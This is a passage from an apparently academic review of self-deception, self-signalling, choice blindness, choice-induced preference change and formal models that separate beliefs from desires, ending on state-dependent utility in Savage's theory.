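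The evidence that people avoid information is stronger. Ganguly and Tasoff (2017) offered students free tests for two types of herpes and let them give up 10 dollars to avoid either test. About 5 per cent did so for the milder type and about 16 per cent for the more feared type. Vu and colleagues (2023) combined experiments in which 6,531 people could find out, usually for free, how their choices would affect someone else. About 40 per cent chose not to. People acted generously about 16 percentage points less often when they could stay ignorant than when they were told the effects. Some of the 40 per cent may have been inattentive or incurious rather than protecting a good opinion of themselves.

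Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the gene, and a cheap test can show whether they have it, but few people take the test before they have symptoms. Untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions about things like retirement as if they didn't have the disease, whereas people who knew they had it chose quite differently. Oster and colleagues explain this by optimal expectations. A test would help people plan, but they could no longer go on hoping. Present bias could contribute too, since the distress of bad news is immediate and the benefits of planning come later.

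Bénabou and Tirole propose a better way to tell whether people deceive themselves to stay motivated or because it is pleasant to think well of themselves. Talent sometimes substitutes for effort, as when a student only has to pass an exam. Believing she is clever then tempts her to stop studying, so their theory predicts that she will play down her past successes. If students forget their failures just as readily before such an exam as before a competition in which every mark counts, pleasure is probably their motive.

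## Can an agent be misled by its own statements and actions?

The novelist deceived herself by losing evidence that someone else had given her. People can also produce evidence about themselves through what they say and do, and then treat it as if they had merely found it.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The researchers then said that exercise changes how well people tolerate cold, and that the direction of the change shows whether someone can expect a long and healthy life. They told some students that an increase in tolerance was the good sign, and others that a decrease was. After a minute on an exercise bike, the students put their arms in the water again. Most changed how long they held out in the direction they had been told was good, although doing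 so could not affect their health. Most of the students denied having tried to influence the result, and the minority who admitted it were pessimistic about their hearts.

In a second experiment, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about which voters decide elections. A single vote had the same effect on the result under both theories, but only one theory allowed a student to imagine that by voting she would get like-minded people to vote too. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote.

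### Self-signalling

The model that Bodner and Prelec proposed in 1995 treats such behaviour as *self-signalling*, which means choosing an act partly for what it tells the agent about herself. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, later used it to explain self-deception. The agent has some characteristic θ that matters to her and that she can't observe by introspection, though her acts may reveal it. Its actual value is θ°. Her self-image is a set of probabilities for the values it might have, which she updates after seeing what she does. The total utility of an act x is

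V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ × Σ v(θ) × P(θ given x)

The first term is *outcome utility*, the utility she would get from x if someone imposed it on her. In the second term, v(θ) is how pleased she would be to learn that her characteristic is θ. The sum in this term is the *diagnostic utility* of the act, apart from a constant that doesn't affect her choice, and λ is the weight it has for her. In the standard theory, λ is 0.

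In Jeffrey's theory, an act's value also depends on what it indicates, but his formula uses only the agent's probabilities given the act. Here the agent's actual characteristic matters too, so two people with the same self-image may act differently.

Suppose a student believes that holding out in the water is the sign of a healthy heart, and thinks hers is equally likely to be healthy or unhealthy. Ten more seconds would have an outcome utility of 1 if her heart were healthy, because she would enjoy the challenge, and −2 if it weren't. Learning that it is healthy would be worth 10, and learning that it isn't, 0. Let λ be 0.5, and suppose her heart is in fact unhealthy. Her choice depends on how she will interpret her own behaviour.

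| How she interprets her act | Holding out | Taking her arm out |
|---|---|---|
| At face value | −2 + 0.5 × 10 = 3 | 0 |
| Allowing for her motive | −2 + 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 | 0 |

Under the *face-value rule*, she assumes that only outcome utility influenced her choice. She therefore takes holding out as proof that her heart is healthy, so she holds out and feels relieved. Under the *rational rule*, she recognizes that her wish for good news also influenced her choice. She knows that she would hold out with either kind of heart, so holding out leaves the probability at 0.5. But taking her arm out would still show that her heart was unhealthy, since she would never do that with a healthy one. She therefore endures the pain even though she learns nothing from it.

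To apply the model to statements, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec let θ be the agent's own reading of some evidence. They distinguish three levels of belief. *Deep belief* drives what she does, including what she says. *Stated belief* is what she says. *Experienced belief* is what she concludes from having said it, and it determines how she feels. She attempts self-deception when her stated belief differs from her deep belief, and succeeds if her experienced belief matches the stated one.

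Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student who had nothing to show for about six years of work. One of them saw her announce at a party that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend joked that she would never finish, she threw a glass of sherry in his face. If she took her own words at face value, the announcement convinced her. If she discounted them because she had a motive to say them, the announcement convinced nobody, though "I won't finish" would have been entirely believable. In that case, she had to keep saying that she would finish just to keep the question open. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that this remaining doubt makes self-deceived people so touchy.

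Bénabou and Tirole avoided the paradoxes of self-deception by placing the deceiver and the deceived at different times. In the self-signalling model, both exist at the same time. One part of the mind chooses acts, and another sees only those acts and tries to interpret them correctly. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec speculate that the mind works this way because people pursuing distant goals have to reward themselves along the way, and visible acts are a less corruptible basis for rewards than feelings are. But they admit that their equations would apply equally well to one person deceiving another, so a good fit to the data can't show that the mind is divided.

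### Classifying Korean characters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model on 85 students at Princeton who were unfamiliar with Korean writing. The experiment had two phases.

1. The students saw 100 Korean characters, classified each as more "male-like" or more "female-like", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They earned 2 cents each time they agreed with the majority of an earlier group.
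2. They saw the same characters in a different order. Before each one appeared, they had to guess whether it would be male or female. Then they classified it and rated their confidence again. They earned 2 cents for each correct guess and 2 cents for each correct classification, but learned their total only at the end.

In the second phase, 40-dollar bonuses went to the three most accurate classifiers in one group and the three most accurate guessers in the other.

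Suppose a student guesses "male" and the character then looks female to her. Calling it male lets her think she guessed correctly, but it can't make the guess correct, and it will probably lose her 2 cents. Let a be the value to her of a correct guess and c the value of a correct classification, including any effect on her hopes of a bonus. If θ is her deep probability that the character is male, she will call it male when

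c × (2θ − 1) + λ × a × [E(θ given "male") − E(θ given "female")] > 0

Each E is the probability she will hold after giving that answer. "Male" is better news than "female" under both rules of interpretation, so the term in brackets is positive. Students should therefore confirm their guesses more often when a is larger and less often when c is larger.

Now suppose she is certain deep down that the character is female, so θ is 0. If she interprets herself by the rational rule and would confirm her guess whatever she saw, answering "male" leaves her at 0.5. Answering "female" would take her to 0. The condition becomes

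−c + λ × a × 0.5 > 0, or λ > 2c/a

Above this threshold she always gives the self-serving answer, and it never convinces her.

The derivation assumes that "male" and "female" are equally informative answers, but they are not for someone who always says "male". Without that assumption, the threshold is 2c/(a − c). If a is 4 and c is 1, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If a is no larger than c, no weight is enough. The predictions about raising a and c still hold.

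The table shows how often each pattern occurred, as a percentage of trials.

| Pattern | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent: the guess and both classifications agreed | 42.2 | 43.8 |
| Honest: the student kept her first classification and admitted a wrong guess | 27.8 | 24.3 |
| Self-deceptive: she changed her classification to match her guess | 18.3 | 23.4 |
| Inconsistent: she changed it although her guess had matched it | 11.7 | 8.6 |

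People sometimes change their minds about ambiguous shapes for no reason, and the last row shows how often this happened. Self-deceptive patterns exceeded this baseline by 6.6 percentage points in the first group and 14.8 in the second. Students with a bonus for guessing changed their classification 16 per cent of the time when it matched their guess and 49 per cent of the time when it didn't. For the other group, the figures were 22 and 40 per cent.

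A habit of pressing the same key twice could produce a gap in both groups, but it wouldn't explain why the gap was larger when the bonus was for guessing, unless the bonus also made the guesses more memorable. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because the 30 students with the strongest bias had been the most accurate in the first phase. They agreed with the majority 66.2 per cent of the time in that phase and 62.8 per cent in the second.

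These 30 students confirmed their guesses 76 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for 20 moderately biased students and 53 per cent for the rest. The moderately biased students became more confident after confirming a guess. The strongly biased ones did not, but they lost some confidence when they admitted a wrong guess. This roughly fits the idea that the moderate group took their answers at face value and the strongly biased group didn't, since it is hard to believe that three quarters of one's blind guesses are right. However, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec inferred awareness from how often students confirmed their guesses rather than measuring it directly, and the strongly biased group's loss of confidence was only marginally significant.

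### Motive without intention

Mele thinks that the students in the cold-water experiment could have deceived themselves without intending to. On his reading, their wish for long lives led them both to try to shift their tolerance and to believe that they weren't trying. This doesn't require that they also believed, even unconsciously, that they were trying.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever shifted a student's tolerance must have registered both her natural limit and the one she was faking. Wishful thinking would have to create evidence here as well as misread it, but it could create that evidence without registering both limits. A student who weighs the pain against her hope of good news at every moment will hold out longer than she otherwise would have, and no part of her has to calculate when she would have stopped. The agent in the self-signalling model also maximises total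 utility directly, without first working out what she would do if only outcome utility mattered.

They also argue that self-deception can fail, as it did for the students who admitted trying and stayed pessimistic, whereas a bias must change a person's beliefs to count as one. But Mele could reply that the wish for good news biased these students' actions, not their beliefs.

Two results are harder for him to explain. The most biased students in the Korean experiment confirmed their guesses quickly, but they should have taken longer if they had been searching a female-looking character for male features. This counts against a biased search for evidence, though a wish can also make someone stop looking. The other result comes from a stroke patient who seemed unaware of things on his left. When asked whether a target was present, he denied seeing targets on his left much faster than he answered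 when there was no target. He had apparently detected them and so didn't need to search elsewhere. This is the clearest case of one response conveying two contradictory messages, but the patient had brain damage, and detecting something may fall short of believing that it is there.

Other experiments suggest how people can deny what they are doing without contradicting themselves. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed their pain tolerance to get good news about the future quality of their skin, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. The proposed explanation is that people are unsure how much of their behaviour they control, and give whichever answer suits them. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010) reports four experiments in which participants followed dots as fast as they could, after hearing that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence.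 They deceived themselves only when the feedback on their speed was vague. Both findings are consistent with Mele's account, but also with an agent who takes her acts at face value.

The experiments therefore show that people will act to get good news about themselves, sometimes despite drawbacks, and that many don't recognise this as their motive. The experiments can't show whether anyone intends to deceive herself, because a hidden intention and a wish alone would lead to the same acts and denials.

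### Defending a choice one didn't make

People also draw conclusions from choices they wrongly think they made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other one instead. People objected at the time to only 13 per cent of the swaps, and usually gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

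*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the swaps had lasting effects. Forty people chose one face from each of 15 pairs, with three swaps per person, and then chose again without any swaps. They noticed about a third of the swaps, counting those they mentioned only at the end. They also rated the faces from 1 to 10 twice, first just after explaining their choices and again at the end, when they saw each face alone.

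| | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face the second time | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| First rating: original choice minus rejected face | 1.49 | −0.35 |
| Final rating: original choice minus rejected face | 1.2 | 0.2 |

People repeated their original choice 43.8 per cent of the time when they hadn't noticed the swap and 82.5 per cent of the time when they had. But someone with a strong preference is probably more likely both to notice a swap and to choose the same face again, so the difference may not be due to noticing. The comparison in the table doesn't have this problem, because the researchers placed the swaps at random and counted all of them, whether or not people noticed them.

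People also looked at the rejected face for longer after a swap, and familiarity might have made it more attractive. To test this, a second experiment had some participants look at the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They repeated their original choice 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent after a swap. Familiarity may explain some of the change, but not all of it.

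Some people may notice a swap and keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 64 participants, who chose between pictures on a computer. Their pupils widened after swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised, whether or not they reported anything. When asked later, they also identified swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time. But Johansson and colleagues cite their own eye-tracking study, in which pupils widened only after reported swaps. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable, so some silence is probably due to trust or politeness. Still, in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, people accepted some false choices as their own even after being told to look out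 for them.

Politeness can explain why someone defends the wrong photograph. It is a less plausible explanation for why she later rates that face higher when it appears alone, though she might do so to stay consistent with what she said.

Choice blindness is a problem for anyone who relies on people's explanations of their preferences, because people can fluently explain a choice they never made. The participants may still have had preferences to begin with, since they chose the same face again more than nine times in ten when there was no swap.

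### Does choosing change what people like?

Since a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, psychologists have asked people to rank or rate a set of things, choose between two they placed close together, and then rank or rate the set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls, which researchers call *spreading*. The standard explanation is that people find it uncomfortable to think well of something they turned down, and change their attitudes to remove this *cognitive dissonance*.

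Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that spreading can appear even when nobody's preferences change, because a choice reveals information that an imperfect ranking missed. Suppose half of a group really prefer print A to print B and half prefer B. Each time they rank the prints or choose between them, they have an independent 0.8 chance of expressing their real preference. Of those who rank A first, 80 per cent really prefer it, so

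0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

of them will rank it first again. Now consider only those who rank A first and then choose it. About 94 per cent of them really prefer it, and about 76 per cent will rank it first again. Choosing A seems to have strengthened their preference, but it has only picked out the people who preferred A all along.

The same mistake can affect experiments that use only choices. Egan, Santos and Bloom offered children and monkeys a choice between two equally liked items, and then between the rejected item and a third. The subjects chose the rejected item less than half the time, as if they had come to like it less. Slight but stable preferences could produce the same result. If someone chooses an apple over a banana because she slightly prefers it, three rankings of apple, banana and cherry remain possible, and the banana ranks above the cherry in only one of them. She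 should therefore choose the banana over the cherry about a third of the time.

To separate the two effects, Chen and Risen had people rank fifteen prints twice. Some chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth before doing the second ranking, and others chose after it. The table shows the average spreading between the two rankings, measured in rank positions.

| | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
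|---|---|---|
| First study, 80 people | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second study, 100 people | 1.94 | 0.94 |

A choice can't affect a ranking that came before it, so the right-hand column shows how much spreading to expect without any change of preference. The difference between the columns wasn't significant in the first study and was marginal in the second, in which people knew they would receive the print they chose. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the theorem Chen and Risen offered for their argument is false as stated, though a version of it holds in a special case. Neither the two studies nor the example of the two prints depends on the theorem.

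Researchers have since corrected the method, and most of the evidence now suggests that choosing itself changes preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants in total. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, and no sign that it arose because unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. In one experiment that Johansson and colleagues describe, people tried to choose between two holiday destinations that supposedly flashed up too briefly to see. Only nonsense symbols appeared, so the choices could not have reflected people's tastes, but they still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they thought they had chosen.

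Card tricks and nonsense symbols have the same advantage, because the experimenter decides what people will think they chose. In both cases, believing that one has made a choice seems to be enough to change one's preferences. Johansson and colleagues therefore suspect that people learn what they like partly by observing their own choices, much as the student in Heidhues and colleagues' model learned from her own behaviour how enjoyable parties must be. Someone who is handed the wrong photograph may come to like that face without wishing to, because she draws a reasonable conclusion about her taste from a choice she didn't make.

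## What is gained by representing desires separately from beliefs?

Someone who accepts the wrong photograph as her own choice believes she preferred that face, although she had just preferred the other one. A model of her must represent both what she prefers and what she believes she prefers. The standard theory represents beliefs with a probability function and desires with a utility function, but it has no obvious way to represent a belief about a desire.

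### The Humean picture

David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". In *Desire as belief II* (1999), David Lewis takes this to mean that our actions serve our desires according to our beliefs. Hájek and Pettit explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that Hume also held that no belief rationally requires a corresponding desire, and no desire a corresponding belief. On this view, a perfectly rational person could combine any beliefs with any desires.

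Savage's theory represents desires separately from beliefs, so a modeller can change the utility function and leave the probabilities alone. Jeffrey's theory separates them less fully, because a rumour about longer hours can lower the desirability of a promotion. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, note that only the desire for a maximally specific possibility is independent of belief.

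Neither theory includes the agent's beliefs about her own desires. A modeller can add them, as Pettigrew did for the prospective parent, but then someone who is sure that she wants a promotion acts just like someone who wants one. The model has no separate desire that could lead her to act against that belief. Heidhues and colleagues model people who misread their own motives, and they do represent desires separately from beliefs about those desires.

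### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In the 1980s, Michael Bratman argued that intention is a third attitude that doesn't reduce to belief and desire. Someone may want to go to a concert tonight and also to stay home, but she can't sensibly intend both. Once she intends to go, she stops weighing the alternatives, works out how to get a ticket, and rejects plans that clash with the concert. Computer scientists used this idea to design *belief-desire-intention* models, which describe an agent by all three attitudes.

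In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention using simpler operators, including one for the agent's beliefs and one for her goals. An agent has a *persistent goal* if she believes something isn't yet true, aims to make it true, and won't give up until she believes she has succeeded or never can. An intention is, roughly, a persistent goal of doing something oneself. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff instead gave belief, desire and intention separate operators, and compared rules for giving up intentions. A *single-minded* agent keeps an intention until she believes she has fulfilled it or can't. An *open-minded* agent also drops it if she no longer has the goal behind it. Like resolute choice, these rules apply once the agent has a plan and don't determine which plan she should make.

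Some later logics define beliefs and desires in terms of rankings of possible worlds. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (2019) does this for programmed agents and treats an overwhelming desire as one the agent always prefers to its alternatives.

### Two rankings of the same worlds

In *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, Lorini (2021) gives each agent two rankings of the worlds she can't rule out, one by plausibility and one by desirability. Neither ranking constrains the other.

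- *Belief*: she believes p if p is true in all the most plausible worlds.
- *Desire*: she desires p if p is false in all the least desirable worlds.
- *Strong desire*: she strongly desires p if every world where p is true is more desirable than every world where it is false.
- *Realistic preference*: she compares p with q using only the most plausible worlds. An optimist compares the best worlds of each kind, and a pessimist compares the worst.

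Desire in this sense is weak. If an employee desires a promotion, she also desires a promotion and a broken leg, because no world with both is among the worst. Strong desire doesn't have this consequence.

Lorini also defines two ways of revising a desire. Suppose the employee cares about her job and having free evenings, and at first would rather not have the promotion. *Radical revision* moves every world with the promotion above every world without it, and keeps the old order within each group. *Conservative revision* moves only the worst of the worlds without the promotion to the bottom.

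| Rank | At first | After conservative revision | After radical revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free evenings only | Free evenings only | Promotion and free evenings |
| 2 | Promotion and free evenings | Promotion and free evenings | Promotion only |
| 3 | Neither | Promotion only | Free evenings only |
| 4 | Promotion only | Neither | Neither |

At first she doesn't desire the promotion, because the worst world includes it. She does desire it after either revision. Conservative revision reverses only one comparison, much like Hansson's smallest possible change. She would still most like to keep her evenings and her present job. Radical revision reverses three comparisons and gives her a strong desire for the promotion. Her beliefs about the world stay the same in both cases.

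Because the rankings are separate, Lorini can link them with an explicit condition. To model wishful thinking, he restricts the plausibility ranking so that an agent believes whatever she strongly desires, unless she already believes the opposite.

### An employee who is wrong about what she wants

Suppose now that the employee believes she desires the promotion but does not actually desire it. Let Dp mean that she desires it, and let B stand for belief. Then B(Dp) is true and Dp is false. Whether a logic allows this depends on three axioms.

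- *Positive introspection*: if Dp, then B(Dp).
- *Negative introspection*: if not Dp, then B(not Dp).
- *Consistency*: she never believes both a proposition and its negation.

The employee doesn't desire the promotion, so by negative introspection she believes that she doesn't. But she also believes that she does, which violates consistency. To allow her mistake, a logician must drop negative introspection or let her hold contradictory beliefs, as Gur and Sackeim thought self-deceivers do. The logician can keep positive introspection, which together with consistency excludes the opposite mistake, in which someone wants a promotion but believes that she doesn't.

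Lorini's definitions also rule out the employee's case. Her desirability ranking is the same in every world she can't rule out. So if she doesn't desire the promotion, she doesn't desire it in any of those worlds, and she therefore believes that she doesn't desire it. The only exception is an agent for whom no world is most plausible, who counts as believing everything. Letting the ranking vary between worlds would allow the employee's case, because she could then desire the promotion in the worlds she finds most plausible but not in the actual one.

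So an agent may have separate beliefs and desires and still be unable to misjudge her desires. The reverse is also possible. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) defines desires in terms of beliefs. Each agent has a *belief base*, a list of the sentences she explicitly believes, and she desires p if the list includes "p brings me a reward". In the paper's example, a mother wants her son to tidy his room. She can threaten to forbid television, promise him crepes, or persuade him that tidying needn't be tiring. Any two of these will reverse his preference, and each works by changing what he believes.

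Their definitions nevertheless allow the employee's mistake. Her list could include "I believe that the promotion brings me a reward" but not "the promotion brings me a reward". She would then believe that she desired the promotion without desiring it. This is possible because de Lima and colleagues don't assume that people know their own beliefs.

The employee has to decide whether to apply and, if she gets an offer, whether to accept. The logics use only rankings, so this example borrows numerical values from decision theory. Applying takes 1 unit of effort and leads to an offer half the time. She believes that the promotion is worth 10 more to her than her present job, but it is really worth 5 less. By her own estimate, applying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

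| What she acts on | Applies? | Accepts an offer? | Real expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her desire, both times | No | Would refuse | 0 |
| Her belief about her desire, both times | Yes | Yes | 0.5 × (−5) − 1 = −3.5 |
| Her belief when applying, her desire when deciding on the offer | Yes | No | −1 |

If we include the mistaken belief in the model, we can predict that she will sincerely say she wants the promotion and expect to accept it. If she acts as in the last row, her refusal will surprise her, though she has learned nothing new about the job. A naive agent whose desire had really changed could make the same choices, but that agent would have been right about what she wanted when she applied.

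The operators for belief and desire don't settle which row is correct. Lorini defines choice only for games in which everyone acts once, and his agents act on their desires, not on their beliefs about them. If the employee chose this way, she would never apply for a promotion she says she wants. The last row requires a further assumption, perhaps that people plan distant choices by what they believe they want and feel their actual desires only when the choice is close. With intentions added, an employee who keeps to her plans might even accept an offer she doesn't want. These logics also don't explain how she would discover her mistake.

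### Are desires beliefs about what is good?

Some philosophers think the Humean picture separates beliefs and desires too sharply, because a judgement that something is good seems able to move people by itself. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published 1988) describes a philosophy department where you are voting on which of two candidates to hire. One is your old friend and a pleasant colleague. The other is thoroughly disagreeable but slightly better at philosophy, and you vote for him because you believe hiring him would be good. An anti-Humean can say that this belief moved you to act against your desire. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate.

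Lewis then tries to refute the view that rational desires match beliefs about the good. For any proposition A, let Å be the proposition that A would be good, and measure desires on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest version of his argument runs as follows.

1. *Desire as belief*: a rational agent's desire for A always equals her probability for Å.
2. *Invariance*: learning that A is true doesn't change how much she desires A.
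3. She may update her beliefs by conditionalisation.
4. From 1 and 2, learning A must leave her probability for Å unchanged, so A and Å must be independent.
5. Some evidence makes A and Å dependent, even if they were independent before.
6. So she can't always satisfy the first three premises, and Lewis gives up the first.

Suppose the employee thinks she has a 0.5 chance of getting the promotion and, independently, a 0.5 chance that getting it would be good. A well-informed friend tells her only that at least one of these is true. Three of the four equally likely cases remain, and the promotion would be good in two of them, so her desire for it rises to 2/3. But she gets the promotion in two of the remaining cases, and it is good in only one of those, so her desire would fall to 1/2 if she learned that she had it, which invariance forbids. According to Hájek and Pettit, requiring only that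 desire and belief be nearly equal doesn't help, because the gap can be large.

Bradley and List reply that the friend's news mixes fact with value. They treat each possible world as having two parts, all the facts and all the truths about what is good, and let the agent's probabilities for the two parts be independent. Then purely factual news never changes her probability that the promotion would be good, and the first two premises are compatible. They argue that we should give up invariance if facts and values are correlated. This seems right, because if the firm promotes only people who will thrive in the new job, an offer is evidence that the promotion would be good for her, and she should want it more.

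In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) object that invariance already conflicts with Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis uses. On Jeffrey's usual scale, news that the agent already knows has desirability 0. If the employee values the promotion 10 units above her present job and has a 0.4 chance of getting it, news that she got it has desirability 6 and news that she didn't has desirability −4. At a probability of 0.9, the figures are 1 and −9, and once she is certain of the promotion, its desirability is 0. The change in probability alters how much the news would add to what she expects, but not her ranking of complete possibilities.

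They nevertheless reject the first premise, for a different reason. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good for Ann to survive, so you can't be much more certain that it would be good for both to survive. The first premise then implies that you should want both to survive hardly more than you want Ann to, but most people would want it about twice as much. *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome 1991) avoids the problem by equating rational desire with *expected* goodness, which allows for more than two levels of goodness. If one survivor is worth 1 and two are worth 2, the desire for both to survive is twice as strong.

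Other replies leave the first premise closer to its original form. Hájek and Pettit suggest that what "good" means may depend on the agent's state of mind, so Å can become a different proposition when her beliefs change. Lewis had objected that this reply is too easy, since one can always find some proposition with the required probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious theories of ethics do make goodness depend on the agent's state of mind. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that the anti-Humean can adopt a causal decision theory or restrict Lewis's refutation to highly idealised agents. Bradley and Stefánsson think their example of the drowning friends also defeats the simple causal version.

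Lewis's argument therefore doesn't rule out that rational desires match beliefs about value, though they would have to match expected goodness or something similar. But even a perfect match in rational people wouldn't make desire and belief the same state. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that many Humeans could accept the match as a requirement of rationality, which ordinary people often violate. A model needs separate desires to describe an employee who thinks a promotion would be good and still doesn't want it.

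### Preferences written as probabilities

*Active inference*, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, seems not to separate desires from beliefs. An agent can reduce the gap between its predictions and its observations by changing its predictions or by acting on the world. Such an agent might stay in a dark room, where nothing would surprise it, so modellers give it *prior preferences*, which are high probabilities for the observations it is supposed to seek. *Active Inference* (2026) describes these preferences as logarithms of prior probabilities.

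Suppose an agent's prior preferences give 0.8 to a promotion and 0.2 to no promotion. The agent judges a plan partly by its *risk*, which measures how far the outcomes it predicts differ from those it prefers:

risk = Σ Q(o) × ln[Q(o)/C(o)]

Q(o) is the predicted probability of outcome o under the plan, and C(o) is its probability in the prior preferences. If applying gives a 0.5 chance of promotion, its risk is about 0.22. Not applying makes promotion impossible, so its risk is ln(1/0.2), about 1.61. The other part of the score, *ambiguity*, is 0 if the agent will see clearly whether it is promoted, so the agent applies because that has the lower risk.

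Prior preferences don't work quite like utilities, however. A plan that made the promotion certain would have a risk of ln(1/0.8), about 0.22, the same as a plan that gave it an even chance. The agent would be indifferent between the two and would like a 0.8 chance best. An expected utility maximiser who wanted the promotion would choose certainty. The difference shrinks as the preferred probability approaches 1.

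Some supporters of predictive theories of the brain conclude that there are no desires, only predictions. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) accept that the mathematics has no term for desire, but deny that this conflicts with explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. *Active Inference* identifies beliefs with the agent's updated probabilities for the hidden causes of its observations, and desires with its prior preferences.

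How a probability behaves matters more than whether it is called a belief or a desire. If an agent's 0.8 probability of promotion were an ordinary belief, ten years without a promotion should lower it. A probability that stays at 0.8 and keeps leading the agent to apply works as a desire. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) makes the related point that perception draws conclusions from observations the agent has already made, whereas action would have to start from observations the agent only wants. Active inference deals with this by building a tendency towards the desired future into the quantity the agent minimises, and the paper traces several of the theory's problems to that step.

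An active inference agent can't be wrong about its prior preferences unless the modeller also makes the agent infer them. The table compares the frameworks in their basic forms.

| Framework | Can desire change alone? | Can the agent be wrong about its desires? | Is there a rule of choice over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's expected utility theory | Yes, if the modeller lets utilities change | Only if the modeller adds beliefs about utilities | Yes, backward induction |
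| Belief-desire-intention models | Yes, within the limits of the axioms | Depends on the introspection axioms | Only for keeping or dropping intentions |
| Lorini's logic | Yes | No, if some world is most plausible | No |
| The logic of de Lima and colleagues | No, only through beliefs about rewards | Yes | No |
| Desire as expected goodness | No, only through beliefs | Not represented | Borrowed from decision theory |
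| Active inference | Yes, if the modeller changes the prior preferences | Only if the agent has to infer them | Yes, comparing plans by risk and ambiguity |

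## Can an agent's choices show whether its beliefs or its desires have changed?

A smoker bought health insurance last year but turned down the same policy this year. Her beliefs may have changed, so that she now thinks she is unlikely to fall ill. Or her desires may have changed, so that she thinks illness is as likely as before but cares less about how well off she would be if she fell ill. A model can represent these two changes separately, but her choices may not show which one happened.

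### One set of choices, many beliefs

Suppose the policy doesn't affect her health. It makes her 6 units of utility better off if she falls ill and 2 units worse off if she doesn't. The table gives two explanations for each year's choice.

| | Probability of illness | Gain if ill | Loss if healthy | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year, first explanation | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
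| Last year, second explanation | 0.1 | 6 × 5 = 30 | 2 × 5/9 = 1.11 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| This year, her belief changed | 0.1 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2 |
| This year, her desire changed | 0.5 | 6 × 1/5 = 1.2 | 2 × 9/5 = 3.6 | 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2 |

The second row changes the probabilities of illness and health from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.9, and multiplies every utility in illness by 5 and every utility in health by 5/9. Since 0.1 × 5 and 0.9 × 5/9 both equal 0.5, the first two rows give the same expected utility to every other policy or bet as well. The last two rows match in the same way, so no choice of this kind can distinguish a smoker who underrates the risk from one who cares less about illness.

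In the second and fourth rows, her utility is *state-dependent*, meaning that the same outcome has a different utility in illness than in health. According to *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026), economists have argued that such utilities describe insurance decisions more realistically.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general argument. Let P be one probability function and Q any other that gives every state some chance. Then for any act f,

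Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) = Σ Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s) × u(f(s))]

The expression in brackets is a state-dependent utility function. With Q, it gives every act the same expected utility as before, so the agent makes the same choices. Choices reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state.

### How Savage gets a single probability

Savage's theorem nevertheless assigns the smoker a unique probability of illness, because it represents her with a utility function that is the same in every state. Only the first and third rows of the table meet this condition. An economist who relies on the theorem will therefore conclude that her probability fell from 0.5 to 0.1, even if what changed was how much she cared.

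Savage's axioms don't justify the condition. State neutrality is meant to make a consequence equally good in every state, but an axiom about preferences can only require the agent to rank consequences in the same order in every state. Multiplying all her utilities in illness by 5 doesn't change that order. If her probability of illness is lowered to compensate, her preferences between acts don't change either, so she satisfies every axiom under both descriptions.

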